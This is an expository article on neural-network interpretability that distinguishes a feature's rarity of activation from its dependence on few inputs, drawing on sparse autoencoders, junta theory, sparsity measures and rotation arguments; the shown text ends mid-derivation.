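# Rarely Active Features and Features That Depend on Few Inputs: Two Meanings of a Localised Neural Feature

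## What a feature is and how a sparse autoencoder finds one

In neural network research, a feature is a single number that a network computes from its input. The output of one neuron is a feature, and so is any other quantity that varies with the network's input. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, uses features as its basic units. Researchers often call a feature "sparse" or "localised", which can mean either that it is active on few inputs or that its value depends on only a small part of each input.

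A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one example, the model holds 2,048 numbers for each token at a given depth, and a feature turns them into a single number. This feature is rarely active, because the result is zero for about 999 tokens in 1,000, but it depends on all of its input, because it has a non-zero weight on every one of the 2,048 numbers.

Such a feature is ordinary. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a public collection of feature dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen language models. Four of these models represent each token with 2,048 numbers. Their narrower dictionaries have about 32,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active on any one token, and their wider ones have about 128,000, of which 100 are active. The average feature is therefore active on about 0.08 to 0.3 per cent of tokens.

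### Neurons and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each number in its input by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It outputs the total if the total is above zero, and zero otherwise.

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(u) = \max(0, u)$$

Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5 and the bias is −1. The input (1, 0, 1) gives 2 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the neuron is active. The input (0, 1, 1) gives −1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so it is inactive. Training adjusts the weights and the bias over many examples to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The weights determine which inputs matter and how much. Making the bias more negative makes the neuron active less often, though it still weighs the same three inputs.

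Transformers, the networks behind current language models, arrange such units in layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the residual stream connects these layers. Each token has its own stream, a vector that starts as the token's embedding (a list of numbers the model has learned for that token). Every layer takes weighted sums of the vector's coordinates, computes something from them, and adds the result back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the embedding plus everything earlier layers have added. Some of this comes from other tokens, because attention layers copy information from one token's vector to another's. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

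Layers read from the residual stream and write to it linearly, so one could rotate the whole space, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having no privileged basis, meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any coordinate system. A layer of neurons does have a privileged basis, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation would change the outcome. The number of coordinates a feature depends on is therefore more informative when those coordinates are neurons than when they are axes of the residual stream.

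### Superposition

Some neurons have one meaning, but many respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

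Superposition is the usual explanation. A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks store features along such overlapping directions, and so hold more features than they have dimensions. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too. If features are rare, though, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and a threshold can remove the small false signals.

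They tested the idea on a network small enough to examine in full. Its input *x* is a list of made-up features, each of them zero with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector *Wx* and then approximates the original list as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*). With five features, two dimensions, and every feature active all the time, the trained network represented the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. A version without the ReLU represented only as many features as it had dimensions, however rare the features were.

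Real language models are probably crowded in the same way. Elhage and colleagues estimated in the 2021 framework paper that, at the midpoint of a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers.

Neurons can have several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. For example, suppose there are four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token, and the network has a single on-off neuron. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the network predicts the correct token there and splits its probability evenly among three tokens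 the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. A neuron that fires in two contexts gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.7, because the network then always splits its probability evenly between two tokens.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along overlapping directions, inspecting neurons one at a time will miss them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the usual tool for finding the directions instead. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on activations recorded from the first. It takes an activation vector *x* with *d* coordinates, converts it into a list *z* of *n* feature values, with *n* usually much larger than *d*, and rebuilds *x* from *z*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, write the basic version for a residual stream like this:

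$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder; $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are biases. Each of the *n* hidden units is a dictionary feature with two directions. Row *i* of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes as a detector. Together with the biases, it determines when feature *i* is active. This encoder half of the feature is the same kind of neuron as in the worked example, but with 2,048 inputs instead of three. Column *i* of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction in proportion to its value $z_i$. Gao and colleagues initialise the two directions to be equal, but they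 can diverge during training.

Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that with this objective alone, the network could rebuild its input without disentangling anything. Researchers therefore also require that only a few entries of *z* be non-zero. The search for features depends on this requirement because *z* is longer than *x*, so many different lists *z* would rebuild the same *x* if there were no limit on the number of features used.

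Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion recorded activation vectors and dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. One feature they found responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. No single neuron responds this specifically to Arabic script. The neuron whose activity follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Although the feature represents something rare and specific, its direction is spread over many neurons, with coefficients of at least 0.1 in magnitude on 27 of them.

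There are several ways to impose sparsity. The dictionary with the Arabic feature was trained with an L1 penalty, which adds λ‖*z*‖₁ to the loss, the sum of the feature values times a constant λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives fewer active features. The penalty also shrinks the values of features that ought to be active, which harms the reconstruction. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that the penalty can fall without any gain in sparsity, because halving the encoder's parameters and doubling the decoder's weights halves the penalty but leaves the active features and the reconstruction unchanged. The standard remedy is to hold every decoder column at length one.

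Gao and colleagues prefer a method called TopK, which drops the penalty, so the loss is just the reconstruction error. The encoder computes all *n* weighted sums, keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0, the number of features active on one input, at *k*. Gao and colleagues used TopK to train a dictionary of 16 million features on the residual stream of GPT-4.

JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, gives each feature its own threshold θ. A weighted sum above θ passes through unchanged and anything below it becomes zero:

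$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The weighted sum is often slightly positive even when the feature is absent, and a plain ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias would remove them, but it would also make the feature's value too small when the feature is present. A threshold removes them without reducing that value. The loss is ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₀, where ‖*z*‖₀ is L0 itself.

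All of these methods act on the activations, *z*. None has a term that counts or shrinks the entries of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, so nothing in the training rewards an encoder row for containing zeros. The L1 penalty influences the encoder weights only through the feature values they produce. JumpReLU's penalty adjusts only the thresholds, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, so the encoder and decoder weights learn purely to reconstruct, as they do under TopK. The rule about decoder columns does concern weights, but it fixes only each column's length, and a vector of length one can have anywhere from one to 2,048 non-zero entries.

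Zeros in a feature's weights have to be imposed by design. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives each feature a small random set of coordinates before training and holds its encoder and decoder weights at zero everywhere else. On Qwen2.5-3B, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions, a dictionary with seven coordinates per feature kept 84 per cent of a dense dictionary's score for preserving the language model's predictions. These features are rarely active and also read few coordinates, but they read few because their other weights were fixed at zero. The paper lists six other published designs, including TopK and JumpReLU, that all leave the decoder dense.

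### What "sparse" and "localised" describe

Part of the confusion is that people use "sparse" to describe both codes and single features. A code is sparse when few of its features are active on any one input, which neuroscientists call population sparseness. A single feature is sparse when it is active on few inputs, which they call lifetime sparseness. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* describes both. The features of a sparse code must be rarely active on average, but individual features can still be active often. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries contain some features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, though these make up less than 0.06 per cent of the features in a dictionary of 131,000.

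A weight matrix is sparse when most of its entries are zero, which describes the network's connections and not its activity. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers with sparse weights from scratch. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero, so each neuron reads from only a few coordinates of the residual stream. One model uses two neurons and two attention channels to close a quotation with the right mark, and these have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network. Activity in these models is much less sparse, with about one activation in four non-zero. A typical neuron in them has few connections but is active often, which is nearly the reverse of the feature with 2,048 weights.

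"Localised" came from the study of vision, where it meant confined to a small patch of the image. Simple cells in the visual cortex of mammals respond to edges and bars at one place in the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (*Nature*, 1996), Olshausen and Field showed that an algorithm could learn similar patterns. They trained 192 patterns to rebuild 16-by-16-pixel pieces of natural scenes, with a penalty on the patterns' activity much like the L1 penalty above. Most of the resulting patterns occupied a small part of the square. Although the penalty did not limit how many pixels a pattern could cover, training produced both sparse activity and small patches, which may be partly why "sparse" and "localised" are still used together.

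In hearing research the pairing was already looser. *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador, 2008) begins by contrasting a dense code, whose neurons have broad receptive fields, with a sparse code, whose neurons have narrow ones. Its recordings from awake rats showed that a sound strongly drives fewer than 5 per cent of the neurons at any instant. But neurons in the rat auditory cortex have fairly broad frequency tuning, and in the paper "sparseness" explicitly refers only to the fraction active at a given moment.

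A language model has no obvious counterpart to the small patch, because the coordinates of a residual stream don't have neighbours as pixels do. A "small part of the input" could mean a few coordinates of the stream, a few tokens of the text, a few features from earlier layers or a few weights, and a feature can depend on a small part in one of these senses but not in another. Even with 2,048 non-zero weights, the feature that is active on one token in a thousand might respond to a single word and ignore the rest of the text.

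## Exact definitions of rare activity and small input support

How rarely a feature is active depends on both the feature and the data it receives. The number of input variables it uses depends only on the function it computes, and in simple cases one can determine that number from the weights without running the network.

### Firing rate and L0

Pick an input *x* at random from some distribution *D*, such as the tokens of a large body of text, and let $z_j(x)$ be the value of feature *j* on it. The firing rate of the feature is the probability that this value exceeds a threshold τ, usually zero:

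$$p_j = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[z_j(x) > \tau\big]$$

L0 counts across features on a single input:

$$L_0(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[z_j(x) > \tau\big]$$

The symbol **1**[·] stands for 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Its average over inputs is just $p_j$. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages,

$$\mathbb{E}[L_0] = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_j$$

The firing rates of all the features in a dictionary add up to the average number of features active per token, even when features tend to be active together. If a dictionary has 4,096 features and 64 are active on an average token, the rates add up to 64, and the mean rate is 64/4,096, or about 1.6 per cent.

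The identity fixes only the mean rate. Forty of those features could be active on half of all tokens, and the other 4,056 would still average 1.1 per cent. Activation rates are uneven in real dictionaries too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) reports a mean rate of 0.78 per cent for a dictionary with 32 of 4,096 features active, as the identity requires, but the rates of individual features have a long tail. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied features that are active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. In one dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B, a feature tied to output tokens that begin with "R" is active on 16 per cent of tokens, and one tied to output tokens that begin with "Br" is active on 0.6 per cent.

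Researchers who build artificial test data have to choose the spread of the rates separately from L0. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) aims for an average of 60 active features both with the same rate for every feature and with rates that fall steeply from the most common feature to the rarest. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the base rates range from 0.05 to 40 per cent. Its average L0 is 34 among roughly 16,000 features, so the mean rate is about 0.2 per cent, and the highest base rate is nearly 200 times the mean.

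The threshold for rarity also depends on the size of the dictionary, because at a given L0, a dictionary with eight times as many features has one eighth of the mean activation rate. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark built on features from two public collections, therefore uses a different threshold for each. It classes features as low-density below 0.1 per cent in one collection and below 0.012 per cent in the other.

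### What a firing rate is relative to

A feature's firing rate depends on the data. If the Arabic-script feature that Bricken and colleagues found were active on half of all Arabic tokens, its rate would be about 0.08 per cent on the training mix, where such tokens are rare, and 50 per cent on an Arabic newspaper. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) uses this dependence by computing a separate rate for each language's text and looking for features whose activity is concentrated in one or a few languages.

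The choice of threshold also affects how many features count as active. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) built artificial activations from a known number of features and then decomposed them. Counting the non-zero coefficients overestimated the true number, because small spurious coefficients count as much as large ones. They preferred to divide the sum of the coefficients by the largest one. For coefficients of 10, 9, 0.1 and 0.1, this gives 1.92 instead of 4. The measure tracked the true number closely up to about 20 and then levelled off.

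TopK's threshold changes from input to input because it is set by the *k*-th largest weighted sum. Gao and colleagues tried replacing it with one fixed threshold after training. The number of active features then varies from token to token, so L0 can match *k* only on average.

Estimating low rates also takes a lot of data. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) sets the threshold at one millionth and checks only the last token of each of 2,048 passages. A feature that is active on one such token in 10,000 has an 81 per cent chance of never being active in a sample of that size, which would make its estimated rate zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the share of features that look permanently inactive levels off only at around 100,000 examples. Rajamanoharan and colleagues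 used 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 10 million tokens, which is enough for all but the rarest features.

They also found that comparisons between dictionaries can depend on the frequency threshold. TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries had more features active on over 10 per cent of tokens than Gated dictionaries did. But Gated dictionaries had about as many features active on over 1 per cent of tokens as JumpReLU dictionaries, and considerably more when L0 was high.

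### Relevant coordinates, juntas and influence

The cleanest definition of dependence comes from the theory of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) says that a function depends on coordinate *i* if flipping bit *i* changes the output for at least one input. Such a coordinate is called relevant, and the set of relevant coordinates is the function's input support. A function with at most *k* relevant coordinates is a *k*-junta. Equivalently, a function *f* is a *k*-junta if there is a set *J* of at most *k* coordinates and a function *g* such that $f(x) = g(x_J)$ for every *x*.

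Features and most of their inputs are real-valued. *Testing k-submodularity* (2026) gives a version of the definition for real-valued functions whose inputs can take more than two values, in which *f* is a junta on *J* if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) whenever *x* and *y* agree on every coordinate in *J*. The same condition can be applied to a neuron with real inputs. For a single ReLU neuron that can receive any vector as input and has at least one non-zero weight, the support is the set of coordinates with non-zero weights.

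The name "junta" comes from thinking of the function as a voting rule, as Minzer (2021), in *Topics in Combinatorics*, explains. In a dictatorship one vote decides, in a junta only the votes of a small group count, and under majority rule everyone's vote counts a little. The influence of voter *i* measures how much, assuming that everyone votes at random:

$$\mathrm{Inf}_i(f) = \Pr_{x}\big[f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

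Here $x^{\oplus i}$ is *x* with bit *i* flipped. In a dictatorship, the dictator has influence 1 and every other voter has influence 0. In a majority vote among three people, one person's vote matters only when the other two disagree, so each has influence ½. With *n* voters, each has influence of order 1/√*n*. Minzer also defines influence for real-valued functions of ±1 inputs, as the square of half the difference between the function's values at $x_i = 1$ and $x_i = -1$, averaged over the other inputs. For a weighted sum, this is $w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on $x_i$.

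When every bit is an independent fair coin flip, a coordinate is relevant exactly when its influence is above zero. *Optimal Quantum Junta Testing* (2026) shows that any function that ignores bit *i* disagrees with *f* on a fraction of inputs that is at least half the influence of *i*. The proof groups the inputs into pairs that differ only in bit *i*. If *f* has different values on the two inputs in a pair, a function that ignores bit *i* must be wrong on one of them.

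Low influence is a poor sign of small support when the feature is rarely active. For example, a feature that is 1 only if ten particular bits are all 1 is active on one input in 1,024. All ten bits are relevant, but each matters only when the other nine are 1, so each has an influence of 1/512. No bit could have more influence on a feature this rarely active. Flipping a bit can change the output only if the feature is active before or after the flip, so when the inputs are fair coin flips, no influence can exceed $2p_j$, twice the probability that the feature is active.

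A small error is equally poor evidence. Dropping one of the ten bits gives a function that is wrong on one input in 1,024, but a function that is always zero, and so depends on none of the bits, has the same error rate. To show that a rare feature depends on few inputs, one has to measure the errors relative to the inputs on which the feature is active.

### Inputs that do not vary freely

These definitions assume that one can change a single coordinate and leave the rest alone. Real data often don't contain the resulting input.

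Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2*x*₁ + 3*x*₂ − 4), and *x*₂ is 1 on every input in the data. The neuron then computes ReLU(2*x*₁ − 1) on those inputs, and the weight on *x*₂ is effectively part of the bias. The second coordinate is relevant by the strict definition, since setting it to 0 would change the output, but this can't be observed in the data because *x*₂ never varies. An easy correction is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate, which gives zero for *x*₂.

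The correction fails when two inputs are perfectly correlated. If *x*₁ always equals *x*₂, then *x*₁, *x*₂, ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ and 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ have the same value on every example, but the first two have a support of one coordinate and the others have a support of both. A neuron can even have weights of 100 and −100 on the two inputs, which always cancel. No amount of data can determine which formula is right, so the answer has to come from the weights, which depend partly on the training method. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours ½*x*₁ + ½*x*₂ because its squared weights sum to ½, compared with 1 for *x*₁ or *x*₂ alone. It therefore tends to spread a feature's dependence over copies of the same information.

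Influence can also be misleading when some inputs never occur. Ghoukasian and Kratsios define a bit's influence, for any input distribution, as the probability that flipping the bit changes the output on an input drawn from that distribution. They warn that the flipped input may lie outside the data. An extreme case is the exclusive-or of two bits that always agree. This feature is zero on every input that occurs, but flipping either bit always turns it on, so both bits have influence 1.

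Conversely, a dependence can show up only off the training distribution. Suppose a feature is *x*₁ + ReLU(*x*₂ − 100), where *x*₂ never exceeds 5 in the training data. The feature equals *x*₁ on every training input. Small changes to *x*₂ have no effect either, so a test that uses them would find a support of one coordinate. An unusual input, or a researcher who edits the activations, could still push *x*₂ past 100, where it changes the feature.

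The support on all possible inputs can differ from the support on the data. A set *J* is sufficient on the data if some function of $x_J$ matches the feature on every input in the data. There may be several smallest such sets, as with the two correlated inputs. A set that is sufficient on the data is enough to describe what a feature does on ordinary text. Guaranteeing how the feature will behave on adversarial prompts requires the full support, or at least the support on a much wider range of inputs.

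### Graded measures for weights that are never exactly zero

Training on its own almost never produces a weight of exactly zero, so by the strict definition nearly every neuron depends on every input it is connected to. This makes the definition unhelpful, because it treats a neuron with one weight of 5 and thousands of weights of 0.0001 the same as a neuron with thousands of equal weights, although the two are very different.

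One graded version of relevance uses the Jacobian, the table of derivatives $\partial z_j / \partial x_i$, and counts the entries in a feature's row whose magnitude exceeds a threshold. For a ReLU neuron, the entry is $w_i$ when the neuron is active and zero when it is not. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, call the zeros from inactive neurons derivative sparsity, and note that under ReLU it is the same as activation sparsity. The average magnitude of the entry over all inputs is $p_j|w_i|$, so a feature that is active on one token in a thousand will have tiny average entries and can seem to depend on few inputs, even if all its weights are large. Averaging only over inputs on which the feature is active keeps rare activity from being mistaken for small support.

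The Jacobian also misses one kind of dependence under TopK. A coordinate on which a feature has zero weight can raise another feature's sum and push the first feature out of the *k* largest. That coordinate is relevant by the strict definition, but the first feature's derivative with respect to it is zero almost everywhere.

Thresholds on weights or derivatives depend on scale, so the rescaling that lowers an L1 penalty without any gain in sparsity also lowers every Jacobian entry. Several measures avoid this by looking only at the relative sizes of the weights. Hoyer, in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (2004), proposed

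$$\text{sparseness}(w) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \sum_i |w_i| \,\big/ \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

for a vector with *d* entries. It is 1 when a single entry is non-zero and 0 when all entries have the same magnitude. For those who would rather have a count, Yang, Wen and Li (2019), in *DeepHoyer*, square the ratio in the numerator. The result, $(\sum_i|w_i|)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, runs from 1 to *d*.

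The participation ratio is another such count:

$$PR(w) = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^4}$$

This measure comes from physics, where it describes how many sites a quantum state spreads over. *Localized and delocalized modes on random geometric graphs in 1D* (2025) uses it because it equals 1 for a state on a single site and *N* for a state with the same amplitude on all *N* sites.

The magnitudes of the weights (4, 2, 2, 1) add up to 9 and their squares to 25, so the vector has length 5. Hoyer's measure is (2 − 9/5)/(2 − 1) = 0.2. The fourth powers add up to 256 + 16 + 16 + 1 = 289, which gives a participation ratio of 625/289, or about 2.2. All four weights are non-zero, but the ratio is close to that of a vector with only two non-zero weights of equal size. The table compares this vector with the two extremes and with a typical random direction in 2,048 dimensions.

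| Weights | Non-zero entries | Hoyer's measure | Squared ratio | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 2, 2, 1) | 4 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Random, 2,048 dimensions | 2,048 | about 0.21 | about 1,300 | about 683 |

The last row matters for residual streams. For a random direction in *d* dimensions, the participation ratio is about *d*/3. Its entries behave like draws from a bell curve centred on zero, so if their average square is $\sigma^2$, their average fourth power is about $3\sigma^4$. The numerator is then about $(d\sigma^2)^2$ and the denominator about $3d\sigma^4$. *Nonequilibrium quantum states emerging from flippable spins in random networks* (2025) gives the exact average of the inverse, 3/(*d* + 2). A feature that favours no coordinates should therefore have a participation ratio of about 683 in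 2,048 dimensions, so this value is not evidence that the feature is concentrated on a third of the coordinates.

The three counts in that row differ by a factor of three for the same vector, so readers need to know which one a paper uses. The name of a measure is not enough to identify its formula. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, measure how localised a neuron's weights are with the inverse participation ratio, which is high when the weights are concentrated. *A Class of Rényi-based Concentration Metrics for Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) uses "participation ratio" for the sum of magnitudes divided by the square root of the sum of squares, which it applies to determinants of blocks of the Jacobian. This formula would give 1.8 for (4, 2, 2, 1).

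None of these measures is clearly the right one. Hurley and Rickard's *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested common measures against six intuitive requirements, and only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met them all. Hoyer's measure failed one of the six, which requires a vector's sparseness to stay the same when two copies of it are joined end to end. Joining two copies of (4, 2, 2, 1) lowers Hoyer's measure from 0.2 to about 0.15. This is harmless within one model, where every feature reads the same number of coordinates, but it affects comparisons between models of different widths.

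These measures also don't depend on position. Shuffling an image's pixels and the weights in the same way leaves every number in the table unchanged. Lufkin and colleagues use "localised" for receptive fields that cover a contiguous region, but a high score alone doesn't show whether the few pixels involved form a small patch or are scattered across the image.

### Few of what?

Hoyer's method splits a data table into components and the amounts in which each component is present. He points out that the user must first decide which of these should be sparse. A doctor studying disease patterns might assume that each disease is rare but causes many symptoms. Someone looking for parts of images might want each part to appear in few images and affect only a small area. In his experiments on photographs of faces, Hoyer constrained the sparseness of the components and the amounts separately.

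The size of a feature's input support also depends on whether we count raw inputs (pixels or tokens), hidden coordinates (the entries of the vector that the feature reads directly), upstream features (dictionary features from an earlier layer) or incoming weights. Neuroscientists use the term "connection sparsity" when counting connections, which correspond to incoming weights. *AI of Brain and Cognitive Sciences* (2023) lists it alongside population and lifetime sparsity, and measures it by the share of neurons in one group that connect to another.

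The counts can differ greatly for a single feature. A feature that reads the residual stream before the first attention layer may have non-zero weights on all 2,048 coordinates, but it depends on exactly one token, because the stream at that point holds only the current token's embedding.

A neuron can also have few incoming weights but depend on many raw inputs. If every neuron in a network has three incoming weights, each from a different neuron in the layer below, then after seven layers a neuron can depend on 3⁷ = 2,187 raw inputs.

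Incoming weights and hidden coordinates usually match one for one, but not when a network reuses its weights. For example, an image network may slide a three-by-three-pixel filter across a picture and keep the largest response. The resulting feature has nine weights but depends on every pixel.

Upstream features give yet another count. Suppose that an earlier dictionary rebuilds the vector *x* as a sum of decoder directions $d_k$, each multiplied by the value $u_k$ of its feature. Leaving aside the reconstruction error, a downstream feature with weights *w* then computes

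$$w \cdot x = \sum_k (w \cdot d_k)\, u_k + \text{constant}$$

The number $w \cdot d_k$ is called a virtual weight. With $w$ = (4, 2, 2, 1), an upstream feature whose decoder direction is (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has a virtual weight of 5. Upstream features whose directions are proportional to (1, −2, 0, 0), (1, 0, −2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, −4) have virtual weights of 0, because 4 − 4 = 0 in each case. If these four are the only upstream features, the downstream feature has nonzero weights on all four hidden coordinates but depends on only one upstream feature. When there are further nonlinear steps between the two dictionaries, the Jacobian from one to the other replaces the virtual weights. Jacobian sparse autoencoders are trained so that this Jacobian has few large entries.

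### Rotating the hidden space

Any change of coordinates that leaves a network's behaviour intact will leave firing rates intact, but it can completely alter the number of hidden coordinates that a feature reads. Let *Q* be a rotation, which means that $Q^\top Q$ is the identity matrix. Replace every vector *x* by *Qx*, rotate the bias $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ in the same way, and replace the encoder weights $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ by $W_{\mathrm{enc}}Q^\top$. Then

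$$(W_{\mathrm{enc}}Q^\top)(Qx) = W_{\mathrm{enc}}(Q^\top Q)x = W_{\mathrm{enc}}x$$

Every weighted sum is the same as before on every input. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK depend only on these sums, so the same features are active with the same values, and every $p_j$ and L0 are unchanged. If the decoder rotates as well, the reconstruction error is also the same, because rotation preserves distances.

The weights can look quite different after a rotation. The vector (4, 2, 2, 1) has length 5, so some rotation turns it into (5, 0, 0, 0). On the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the original weighted sum is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The same rotation gives that input a first coordinate of 7/5 = 1.4, so the weighted sum is still 5 × 1.4 = 7. The feature now depends on one coordinate instead of four. Hoyer's measure rises from 0.2 to 1 and the participation ratio falls from 2.2 to 1, but the firing rate does not change.

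Reversing the same rotation turns a support of one coordinate into a support of all four. In 2,048 dimensions, a randomly chosen rotation will almost certainly give every feature 2,048 non-zero weights and a participation ratio near 683, whatever it started with. Reducing the supports of a whole dictionary is harder, because all the features share one rotation, which can align at most 2,048 perpendicular directions with the axes. If a dictionary has tens of thousands of overlapping directions, most of them will spread over several coordinates under any rotation.

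Of the four counts, rotating the residual stream changes only the number of hidden coordinates a feature depends on and the number of its non-zero incoming weights. It doesn't change which tokens the feature depends on, because its value on any given text stays the same. It also doesn't change the virtual weights, because the upstream decoder directions rotate with the encoder, and $(Qw)\cdot(Qd_k)$ equals $w \cdot d_k$. For a feature in the residual stream, support in tokens or upstream features is therefore a property of the network, while support in coordinates also depends on the choice of axes.

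## Why neither property implies the other

Rotating the axes changes how many hidden coordinates a feature depends on without changing how often it is active. Neither property implies the other even when the inputs have fixed meanings. Comparing four features of *n* independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, shows this.

| | Active on half of all inputs | Active on a small share of inputs |
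|---|---|---|
| Depends on few bits | A single bit | AND of five bits: 1 input in 32, or about 3 per cent |
| Depends on all *n* bits | Parity of all the bits | AND of all the bits: 1 input in 2ⁿ |

The parity of several bits is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Flipping any bit changes the parity, so parity depends on every bit. It is active on exactly half of the inputs, because flipping the first bit pairs each input that has an odd number of ones with one that has an even number. With 20 bits, parity has the same firing rate as a single bit but 20 times the support. The AND of those 20 bits, which is 1 only when all of them are 1, has the same support as parity but is active on only about one input in a million.

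All four combinations exist, so neither property implies the other, but the two are not completely independent. The feature in the top right corner is active on 3 per cent of inputs, which is the lowest rate possible for a feature of five fair bits that is ever active.

### The minimum support of a rare feature

Suppose that a feature depends on *k* of the bits, which makes it a *k*-junta. Those bits can form 2ᵏ patterns, each with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and the feature has the same value on all inputs that share a pattern. If it is ever active, it is active on at least one whole pattern. Its firing rate *p* therefore satisfies

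$$p \ge 2^{-k}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad k \ge \log_2(1/p)$$

A feature that is active on one input in a thousand must depend on at least ten bits, because log₂(1,000) is about 9.97. One that is active on one input in a million must depend on at least 20. The AND of *k* bits reaches this limit exactly, since it is active on one input in 2^*k*.

By the same argument, the firing rate of a feature that depends on k bits must be a whole multiple of 2⁻ᵏ. For example, a rate of 513/1,024 is almost exactly a half, but only a feature that depends on ten or more bits can have it. No rate strictly between 0 and 1 puts an upper limit on the support, because a feature can always use additional bits to decide a few borderline cases.

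### Sensitivity on the inputs where a feature is active

A feature might depend on ten bits but use only two or three of them on each input, with the first bit determining which others matter. The minimum support doesn't exclude this, since it counts every bit that matters on at least one input. The edge-isoperimetric inequality, a stronger result from combinatorics, rules it out for rare features of fair bits.

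Picture the 2ⁿ inputs as the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, with an edge between any two that differ in one bit. Let *A* be the set of inputs on which the feature is active, and let ∂*A* be the set of edges that run from an active input to an inactive one. Ellis, Keller and Lifshitz (2017), in *On a biased edge isoperimetric inequality for the discrete cube*, state the inequality as

$$|\partial A| \ge |A| \log_2\!\big(2^n/|A|\big)$$

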